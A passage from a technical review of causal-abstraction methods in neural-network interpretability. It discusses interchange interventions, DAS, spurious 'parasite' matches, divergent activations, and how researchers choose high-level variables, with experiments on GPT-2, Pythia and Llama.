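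In their results, the choice of measure also seems to matter. On networks trained in the ordinary way on the task with P, Q and R, linear maps gave "Q and (P or R)" the higher score, particularly in later layers. But even very small one-layer reversible maps reached a near-perfect IIA for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", while none of any size did so for "Q and (P or R)" in the second layer. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network first encoded "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" linearly and later switched to a non-linear code. Nobody knows which algorithm these networks use, so we can't say which family of maps gave the right answer.

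A penalty on complexity does not easily exclude the copying circuit either. Its map checks whether two bits are equal, which is about as simple as a non-linear map can be. Any penalty strict enough to exclude that map would come close to allowing only linear maps.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes other safeguards against contrived maps. Its score for abstractions requires separate groups of variables, penalises maps that assume away a causal influence, and uses interventions on several variables at once. The paper states that these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

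### Demanding success on new inputs

A table of answers is useless for an input that is not in it, so we might accept a map only if it also works on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ordinary held-out pairs are not enough, because Sutter and colleagues always tested on held-out data and their maps still scored well on untrained networks and on formulas that the network did not use. They say it would be interesting to study why the maps generalise so well, given that the proof relies on overfitting.

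In the main indirect object experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers tested on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the reversible map was still perfect, and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on the particular names.

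This is the most encouraging result for the reply, but it only separates a trained model from an untrained one. The experiment did not test whether new names would also separate two algorithms that a trained model might be using. They would not in the copying circuit, because the map there depends only on D1 and D2 and so works for any objects the circuit handles correctly, including untried ones.

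### Accepting the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard, by contrast, are inclined to keep the definition of implementation as it is, with no limit on the map. They see the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments, since it holds even under the causal requirements that were supposed to block them. But they would still keep the definition because the map lets us control the network. If we want the network to behave as though B1 were 0, the map provides an intervention that has this effect, and we can combine it with interventions on other variables without interference. An account of causal explanation concerned with what would happen under intervention requires nothing more. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for gaining this control.

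They then argue that a network can implement an algorithm without the algorithm being a good explanation of what the network does. We usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour we have already observed, such as how a system will respond to unfamiliar inputs or to further training. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two results agree. If she does this with the equality circuit and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to manage the task with arrows in place of faces, because the new comparison only has to set B2. We could not expect this if "B2" existed only in a mapping we had drawn up for shapes and faces. So on their view a good explanation must use parts that are native to the way the system works, and the theorem doesn't provide those.

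They also play down the practical threat. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required interventions, and that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is accurate for the algorithm that stores the first object, whose IIA stayed around 50%, but not for the other results. The reversible maps were close to perfect for the two equality comparisons, for both formulas with P, Q and R, and for the indirect object task in models that could not do it. Training the maps took some care. On the language models, the IIA often stayed low for a long time before jumping, and the smaller models needed higher numerical precision. For one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues found no good map even though the model had learned the task. But a determined researcher with a flexible map can often get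 a high score for an algorithm that the network does not use.

Separating the two notions shows that the theorem leaves the definition of implementation consistent, but that for any network that meets the five conditions, the claim "this network implements this algorithm" adds nothing to "this network computes the same function". The control that comes with the claim can be equally trivial. In the copying circuit, we control the output by "setting B1" only because the map rewrites D2, and we could have overwritten D2 directly.

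Telling a real mechanism from a contrived one then depends entirely on what counts as a good explanation, and Geiger, Harding and Icard offer no formal test for that. They point to evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. This is a reason to prefer such maps without assuming in advance that the encoding is linear. They do not expect one restriction to suit every case, and think the right one may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

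## Spurious matches that pass the test

Linear maps could not make the copying circuit pass as the equality algorithm, which was an argument for allowing only linear maps. Even with that restriction, a network can pass the test for a variable that it does not use. A linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a layer's activations, and a swap along the combined direction can have exactly the effect that the proposed variable should have.

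### An unused direction joined to a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden values h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which is x. h1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The output does depend on h2, but h2 is dormant, meaning it stays at zero for every input, so only h3 carries x to the output.

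We now swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source.

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source, so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Swapping h3 would also have given 5. The two swaps agree for every base and source, so the halfway direction has an IIA of 100% even though it contains no part of h3. h1 determines the size of the change, which then affects the output through h2.

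Trained networks have many dimensions that could form such pairs. In each layer of GPT-2-small, the feedforward part has 3,072 neurons that feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later computation. DAS searches for directions that change the output, and it can find one that combines one of these dimensions with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task, where GPT-2-small must name the person who receives something. They looked for the variable that records which of the two names comes first. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the feedforward part of layer 8, but DAS still found a direction there. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

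| What we swap | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feedforward activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

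Swapping all the feedforward activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet swapping a single direction within them removed almost half of its preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the unused part. They defined the unused part there as whatever cannot be read by the three attention heads that pick out the name. They also replaced the feedforward weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

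### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that faithful directions also fail the test of removing the unused part. In the toy network, h3 is the obviously faithful direction, but lowering h2 by 1 and raising h3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h3 direction counts as unused. Without that part, the swap from x = 5 into x = 1 moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, only 20% of the full effect.

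This result depends on whether we rescale the vector after removing part of it, which shortens it. Wu and colleagues leave it short. If we stretch it back to unit length, as the original code does, the output is 5 again. But then the halfway direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and both vectors point along it once the rest is removed. Without the stretching, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h3 does. So the toy network is too small for the test to distinguish h3 from the halfway direction either way. In larger networks too, the directions in which inputs make activations vary differ from those that later layers respond to, and a faithful representation need not lie entirely within the latter.

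In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments, interpreting an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. This argument may be right, but a researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the direction.

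In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions, each learned from a single pair of facts, that made a larger model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other pair, and that it fits the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer". So neither experiment produced a spurious direction with a high IIA on held-out inputs.

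### Swaps that leave the normal range

In the toy network, ordinary hidden values always have the form (x, 0, x). Swapping h3 produces (1, 0, 5), and swapping along the halfway direction produces (3, 2, 1). No input produces either state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways a swap can leave the normal range. A *harmless* divergence makes no difference to later computation. For example, (1, 0, 5) differs from the ordinary state (5, 0, 5) only in h1. A *pernicious* divergence activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, as (3, 2, 1) does by activating h2. Whether a divergence does harm also depends on the claim, because someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway the swap uses.

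Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the ordinary states for one answer fill a disc, and we take the first coordinate from a point on its right edge and the second from a point on its top edge. The combined point lies about 1.41 radii from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only shape that never has this problem is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured divergence in language models under three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and all three produced it.

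In one of their examples, an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason. A small network answers "A" if any of its three hidden units is active, but on ordinary A inputs only the first or second unit is ever active. The researchers add the average difference between A and B inputs to the activations for a B input. The answer changes to "A", but only because the third unit becomes active. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention also lets a context signal that is normally too weak to matter change the answer to a third option, C. An experiment that never varied the context would not detect this.

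To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment map. The penalty pulls each edited activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the intended variable values. On the price-range task from the original Boundless DAS work, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering IIA. But they point out that smaller divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

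### Parasite features

Even a swap that stays within the normal range can succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* describes spurious matches that combine two directions, both of which may be active in ordinary runs. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs by some property, such as the gender of the subject. A *steering direction* changes the output, for example by making the next verb plural. The two directions need not be connected in the model's own computation. When a map combines them, the result is called a *parasite feature*.

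The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. We add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. We then test a false algorithm, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

We can follow the swap with two numbers, one for gender and one for verb steering. A negative steering value makes the verb singular and a positive one makes it plural. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both have a steering value of −0.5.

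| | Gender | Verb steering | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | singular |
| Source, "the woman" | +1 | −0.5 | singular |
| Base after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | plural |

The source and base differ by (2, 0). The component of this difference along the 45-degree direction between the two axes is (1, 1), and adding it to the base gives (0, 0.5). Swapping the other way, from "the man" into "the woman", gives (0, −1.5), and the verb is singular. The false algorithm predicts both results, although gender never affects the verb in an ordinary run. Swapping both numbers together would have left the verb singular.

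### Three conditions and a theorem

*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can produce such a match under three conditions:

1. A discriminative direction exists. Every input with the property has a value above d along it, and every input without the property has a value below −d.
2. A steering direction exists. The model gives one output whenever the value along it is above t, and the other output whenever it is below −t.
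3. The classes are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each class. In symbols,

gap / spread > (max + t) / (2d).

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between an ordinary state's steering value and the nearer threshold, *max* is the largest steering value in either direction, and *spread* is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The two directions must also not lie along the same line.

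The third condition comes from the proof's choice of a number k. The map measures how far source and base differ along the discriminative direction, multiplies this difference by k, and moves the base that far along the steering direction. If the classes differ, the move is more than 2dk and must carry even the most distant state past the threshold, so we need 2dk to be at least max + t. If the classes are the same, the move is at most spread × k, which must be less than the gap to keep the output the same. A suitable k exists when the third condition holds. In the two-number example, if gender values stay within 0.05 of +1 or −1, with d = 0.9 and t = 0.1, any k between about 0.33 and 4 works.

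Besides the three conditions, the proof requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs. The theorem therefore applies to a model that solves the task, such as one that adds correctly. In the gender experiment, swapping between two sentences about women barely changes the state, so the verb stays singular, but under the false algorithm it should be plural. The researchers avoided this mismatch by training the map to leave the output unchanged when source and base had the same gender.

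Rotations are less likely than general linear maps to produce spurious matches, but they still can. A rotation has to measure the difference and make the change along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the difference. In the two-number example, at most half of the difference in gender can reach the verb. If the gender values were only +0.2 and −0.2, no rotation could raise the steering value from −0.5 to more than −0.3, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map with k = 3 would raise it to 0.7. A second theorem shows that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions, mainly that d must be greater than max + t.

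### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the layer, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of the two resulting values. The researchers searched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer illusions.

For the gender task, they trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 held-out pairs. In Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number agreement correctly, the more flexible maps made the subject's gender control the verb, and rotations had a weaker effect. Results in other models varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap shifted the log-odds of the verb by 2.83 with the more flexible maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2-medium, the shifts were 2.46 and 2.53. A shift of 2.5 multiplies the odds of the intended verb form by about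 twelve, so ordinary DAS, which uses only rotations, found a strong spurious effect in GPT-2-medium.

The second task is more worrying because its variable is plausible, whereas no researcher would seriously propose that gender determines the number of a verb. *MIB*, the benchmark for interpretability methods, hypothesises that a model adding two-digit numbers computes whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. With 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, swapping in the source's value of this variable should remove the carry and give 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such problems. Rotations had failed to find the variable in it, but the more flexible maps found one that worked in layer 20.

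A further test casts doubt on the better method's apparent success. The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Carrying a one does not add 7 to a sum, so a method that can find that effect would probably have found an effect of 10 whether or not the model uses a carry variable.

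They then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model therefore hardly needs the two dimensions found by the map to add. But other components can compensate for a deletion, as the paper notes, and the layer may hold further copies of the carry.

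*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how much copies can matter. Its procedure fits a probe, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting the resulting subspace from the running model reduced relative performance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. Deleting a single direction had suggested the opposite conclusion. The procedure is harder to use in larger layers. With 768 dimensions, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before the budget ran out, and on one task deleting 256 random dimensions was itself very damaging. The result for Llama therefore shows that the model can add without two particular dimensions, but not that layer 20 contains no carry variable.

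Finally, the researchers mapped outputs across the two-dimensional space by moving randomly chosen prompts to points throughout it and recording how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, in a region where the answer did not change. The answer changed only with movement along the other diagonal. The gender task showed the same pattern. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

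Giving a sum without a carry both of the coordinates typical of a sum with one has no effect, and only a mixture of the two does, which is good evidence that the match is spurious. The angle between the directions is weaker evidence. In the toy network, inputs vary along (1, 0, 1) and the output responds to (0, 2, 1), which are about 72 degrees apart even though h3 carries the signal faithfully. This kind of drawing is also possible only when the map uses very few dimensions.

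The evidence suggests that the map for the carry is a parasite feature, though Llama may still encode a real carry variable non-linearly.

### Two inputs that always agree

A spurious match can also come from the choice of inputs, without any alignment map. Take a network with two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. Now suppose X1 and X2 are equal in every input we test.

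The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We match Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with X5. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), all matched values agree. If we set Y2 and X3 to 1, both outputs become 1, whatever the input. The algorithm passes every test, but it treats X2 as the cause of the output when the real cause is X1. The error appears only on inputs such as (1, 0), where the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

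Adding the condition "X1 equals X2" makes all the explanation's predictions correct, but even then it is still wrong about the cause. Explanations that hold only for typical inputs can be useful, but a better remedy is to test inputs on which the two candidates differ. Prompts written from a template often include no such inputs. If the first person named is always the person the question is about, an algorithm that relies on the order of the names will fit as well as one that relies on the question. But researchers can only separate candidates they have thought of, and for any finite set of tests we can construct a network that behaves differently on the next input.

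### Checking which pathway a swap used

A diagnostic is hard to evaluate on an ordinary model because nobody knows which swaps succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt and turn on only when an intervention pushes the activations far enough. Disabling them shows which swaps depended on them.

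DAS readily found these pathways. Liu and Chen trained it on a task of choosing "he" or "she". When the planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful swaps got most of their effect from those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2-small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

They then compared several ways of picking out the spurious successes. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

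| Check | Pathway drives neurons out of range | Each neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest ordinary activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards ordinary ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Measuring distance from ordinary activations, the most obvious check, was often worse than guessing at telling spurious matches from genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a planted pathway lets a small, normal-looking change in activations alter the answer, whereas a genuine success often takes a larger change. Clamping works better because it tests what the answer depends on. The researchers limit each later neuron to the values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.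 Clamping misses pathways that rely on an unusual combination of individually normal values.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps depended on out-of-range neurons. This low rate does not rule out spurious matches, because the same check caught 80% to 94% of the planted successes that used out-of-range neurons but no more than 2.6% of those that stayed in range. Parasite features may well stay in range too, since their steering directions can be active in ordinary runs.

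Other checks miss different problems. The method of Li and colleagues groups inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, so it does not detect a parasite feature that works on every pair. Testing one component at a time can also mislead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a component includes its interactions with other components. As a result, in GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task, components whose importance depends on the state of others looked either irrelevant or more important than they are.

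Liu and Chen also tried to prevent spurious matches during training, by penalising DAS in GPT-2-small for abnormal activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of swaps. They then barred DAS from the directions that carry the real variable. The penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. A researcher testing a false hypothesis is in much the same position, because there is no real variable for DAS to find.

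## Who chooses the high-level variables

Interchange interventions start from an algorithm that a person has written down. Somebody has to suspect that a network compares two pairs of objects, or carries a one, before anyone can swap the matching activations. The human concepts in the finished explanation might therefore come from the researcher and not from the network. Set out in steps, the argument is:

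1. The researcher proposes the algorithm.
2. The test accepts or rejects the proposal, but does not suggest a better one.
3. Several algorithms can pass the test on the same network.
4. The published algorithm therefore reflects what the researcher happened to think of.

The first premise describes current practice fairly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that the space of possible algorithms is vast and that there is no systematic method for choosing candidates from it. Wu and colleagues came up with all four of the algorithms they tested on Alpaca themselves. The next two premises concern the test itself, and researchers have examined both on small networks.

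### Several algorithms in one network

Méloux and colleagues worked with XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer 1 if either is true. The researchers counted 56 ways to compute XOR with formulas that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep.

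One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then searched through ways of assigning the variables of two algorithms to groups of neurons. In total, 159 assignments reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

The researchers repeated this with many networks and other two-input functions. The median network had 8 perfect assignments with two neurons per hidden layer and 3,700 with five. These medians exclude networks that had none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

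These figures are much larger than the number of algorithms, because the same algorithm placed in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. The test was also easy to pass. Two binary inputs give only four cases, so apart from random noise, only 16 pairs of base and source could expose a wrong algorithm. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four. Spare neurons and an easy task seem to make the problem worse, so we can't assume that language models also have thousands of rival explanations. But the result does establish the third premise for some networks, without the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues needed.

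Rival explanations also appear in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same task, though both explanations appeared valid.

Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Likewise, if two algorithms predict the same result for every intervention we care about, we can use whichever is more convenient. But if they disagree about inputs or interventions that nobody has tried, at most one is right, and we need a further experiment to find out which.

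### When every candidate is wrong

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) audited 50 image networks whose workings they could check. Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. If the pointer is below 5, the network should look at the left digit, and otherwise at the right one. The correct answer is "yes" if the chosen digit is 5 or more.

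A separate part of the network processes each of the three digits and outputs a single bit. In the first images the auditor sees, large digits are always red and small ones green. Each bit might therefore encode whether the digit is large, whether it is red, whether it is both, or whether it is at least one of the two. With four possibilities for each of three digits, 4³ = 64 algorithms fit these images.

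The auditor then intervenes by recolouring a digit, replacing it with a digit of the other size, or overwriting a bit. Each time, the procedure picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different answers, then drops the candidates that predicted the wrong one. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention up to a certain size. For interventions that change at most two things in the image, this never took more than six steps. In all 53,496 runs, whenever one of the 64 algorithms was right, the remaining candidates' predictions were right too.

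This counts against a strong version of the third premise. Sixty-four algorithms fitted the observations, but a few interventions removed every rival that made different predictions. The design of the networks helped a great deal because each digit had its own bit, so nobody had to search for an alignment. Méloux and colleagues left the alignment open, so two algorithms could give 159 explanations.

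The audit supports the second premise more directly. In ten of the networks, the researchers trained the pointer's bit to encode size, but the output depended on the pointer through a second pathway and not on that bit. None of the 64 algorithms correctly describes such a network once we can overwrite bits as well as edit images. Yet in every case, the procedure ended with the surviving algorithms in agreement, and they were wrong about at least one intervention that changed no more than two things.

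The procedure can return false results because all 64 algorithms assume that the pointer's bit matters. They never disagree about it, so the procedure never tests the assumption. In one run, it flipped the bit to get information about the left digit. The answer stayed the same because the network ignores the bit, but the procedure treated this as evidence about the left digit. Twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 93% of these false results. Random tests can therefore show that every candidate is wrong, but somebody still has to think of the right one.

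### Where human choices enter

The intermediate variables are the most obvious human choice in an explanation. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms on Alpaca, but a fifth that nobody wrote down might have done better. The natural way to check is to test more algorithms, or a whole family of them.

The researcher also chooses how to describe the inputs and outputs. An auditor who recorded only the size of each digit could not state the hypothesis that a network relies on the ink. Similarly, tests that used only months could not show whether Llama was representing 3 or 15. We can check this choice by describing the inputs in several ways, varying each property separately, or moving to a task with different outputs.

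The class of alignment maps is easier to overlook. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, which of two equivalent formulas looked right depended on whether the maps were linear or small and reversible. A researcher might make that choice before seeing any results.

### A variable's role and its name

An interchange intervention tests what a variable does, so the variable's name doesn't affect the result. If we rename B1 in the equality circuit "the first pair is trustworthy" but keep its rule, every prediction and the IIA stay the same. We can also reverse the values of both B1 and B2, so that 1 means "different", and the circuit still outputs "yes" when B1 and B2 are equal.

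But names matter, because they lead us to expect certain behaviour on inputs outside the test. In the auditor's original images, "the digit is large" and "the ink is red" always have the same value, so swaps between those images would give the same IIA under either name. The two have different values only on an image such as a small red digit. Five of the networks had trained only on images in which size and colour matched. Their bits encoded colour, and the intended algorithm, which uses size, gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the interventions that changed at most two things.

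We therefore need swaps to show whether a named variable has the right effects, and varied inputs to show whether it tracks the thing we named it after. In the ten networks with a second pathway, the pointer's bit matched the size of 99% of digits in the "wrong" colour, so the name "size" was accurate, but the bit had no effect on the answer. By contrast, the subspace that Li and colleagues trained to hold a city's language had effects but did not represent language in general. The more a name implies, the more inputs we need to vary, which is particularly difficult for words such as "belief" and "intention".

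### What makes a good variable

Philosophers have proposed criteria for preferring one variable to another. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) recounts an example that Yablo published in 1992. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at red targets and no others. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say the cause was that the target was scarlet or that it was red. Yablo prefers "red", because "scarlet" leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red. A cause is *proportional* to its effect if it includes what made the difference and no unnecessary detail.

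The same question arises for B1. In the hand-built network, we merged two pairs of values of H1 and H2 into the single value "different". We could instead have used a variable with three values, "equal", "first larger" and "second larger". This algorithm is also a constructive abstraction of the network and agrees with it on all 256 runs. But the answer never depends on which object is larger, so that detail is unnecessary, like "scarlet", and proportionality favours the variable with only the values "same" and "different".

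Proportionality alone, though, favours an even simpler choice, which is to treat the whole first hidden layer as one variable with the values "leads to yes" and "leads to no". This variable contains no unnecessary detail, and an algorithm that uses it passes every swap, but we learn nothing from it about how the network reaches its answer.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises a similar objection to James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, which explains events by what would happen under interventions. Franklin-Hall argues that the theory does not effectively limit the choice of variables, so it can't show why explanations in biology or psychology are sometimes better than more detailed ones, as some philosophers had hoped it would. Depending on how we read it, the theory either fails to favour high-level explanations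 or favours ones that are too abstract.

In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016), Woodward accepts that different variables can lead to different conclusions about what causes what, and defends several criteria for choosing between them. One criterion, which other philosophers and statisticians share, is that interventions on a variable should be unambiguous. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol as a variable that fails this criterion. Constructive abstraction already requires unambiguous interventions, so it excludes total cholesterol but not "leads to yes".

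Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend weighing several virtues of an explanation, with most weight on simplicity, success on new data, and being "hard to vary", which means that no small change to the explanation would improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. An algorithm based on "leads to yes" does badly on new data because it makes no prediction about swapping H1 and H2 alone. Simplicity is harder to apply because the three measures Ayonrinde and Jaburi list can rank the same explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues also report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks.

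A more practical answer is that scientists choose the variables that suit their tools. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* defends justifying the choice by the limits of the available data and modelling techniques. This justification fits interpretability well, since researchers often use linear maps because gradient descent can search them efficiently, and they often use algorithms that they can run on thousands of prompts. These are good reasons to design an experiment this way, but they are not evidence that the network uses the chosen variables.

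### When the data overruled the expected algorithm

Experiments can reject the algorithm researchers expected, so researchers don't always find the concepts they brought with them. This happened when Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months. Small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, use circles, and Llama represents months on a circle too. A natural hypothesis was therefore that Llama finds the month six months after August by moving six steps round a circle of twelve. The transplant into an addition prompt showed that it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 instead.

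The transplant also works in reverse. Inserting activations from "6+8=" into a prompt about months makes the model produce February. Across many sums, this succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

The addition account also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but moving its activations into an addition prompt gives 30, the correct sum. This method gave the correct sum for 63% of the month questions the model had answered wrongly. In those cases, the model seems to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

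Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feedforward neurons. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other feedforward neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into clusters, each of which tracks the sum's remainder after division by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10, which is not how people add. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model becomes more likely to give a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity. The researchers did not assume these divisors but trained probes for every number from 1 to 150, and could reliably recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Testing many divisors depends much less on the researcher's guess than testing one.

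The argument about human concepts still partly applies here. Earlier studies had reported base-10 features in language models, so researchers already knew about the winning hypothesis. Tests on months alone would not have led them to it, because they needed a second task whose outputs could distinguish 2 from 14.

The account also doesn't explain why moving activations into an addition prompt often made 114 more likely as well as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit in these questions, because the sums are always small. They studied only one model and questions that involve addition, and did not work out how the model converts the sum into a month.

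The researcher's ideas limit which algorithms we test, but they do not determine which ones pass. The fourth step of the argument is therefore correct if it means that we may not have tested a better algorithm. This does not imply that the algorithm that passes is a projection of human concepts onto the network.

### Taking variables from the network

Some methods let the network determine more of the explanation. *Causal feature learning*, which Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt introduced in 2014, forms variables by grouping detailed states that have the same effect. We can apply the idea to H1 and H2 in the hand-built network by trying each of their three pairs of values with every setting of H3 and H4. For any given setting, the pairs 1, 0 and 0, 1 give the same answer, and 0, 0 gives the opposite answer. Grouping the pairs by effect produces a variable with two values, without anyone having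 to think of "same" and "different". But we did have to decide to study H1 and H2 as a unit. If we group the states of all four neurons by their effect on the answer, we only get "leads to yes" and "leads to no" again.

With sparse autoencoders, people name the features only after the method has found them. In the comparisons that Muratore and Mathis report, these features usually did worse than DAS at isolating the researcher's variable, by up to 28 percentage points at the best layer. They did better for the carry in Gemma-2-2B, at 44% against 35%. A low score could mean that the autoencoder divided up the activations badly, or that the variable is not one of the network's own units. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it scores every method on variables that researchers chose.

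The partitioning method of Li and colleagues comes closer to recovering an algorithm from scratch, because failed swaps pointed to the variables that the hypothesis lacked. They acknowledge that the method still "depends on a prior task construal". For example, they could recognise that "o1 and o2" was false throughout one group of inputs because they had already described the inputs in terms of o1, o2 and o3.

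Because Muratore and Mathis need only a list of possible answers and a rule for swapping them, they can study tasks for which nobody could write a short algorithm, such as multiple-choice science questions. Gemma-2-2B answered about 80% of the training questions correctly. When they swapped the learned subspace between new questions, the model chose the answer in the same list position as its answer to the source question in 94.8% of pairs.

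The most informative pairs were the 111 in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. The swap carried over the wrong answer in 85.9% of them, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The method therefore follows the model's answer even when it is wrong. But a person still has to describe the output by listing the possible answers, and for the carry in addition, writing that list requires working out the sum. Muratore and Mathis also note that more than one subspace may pass.

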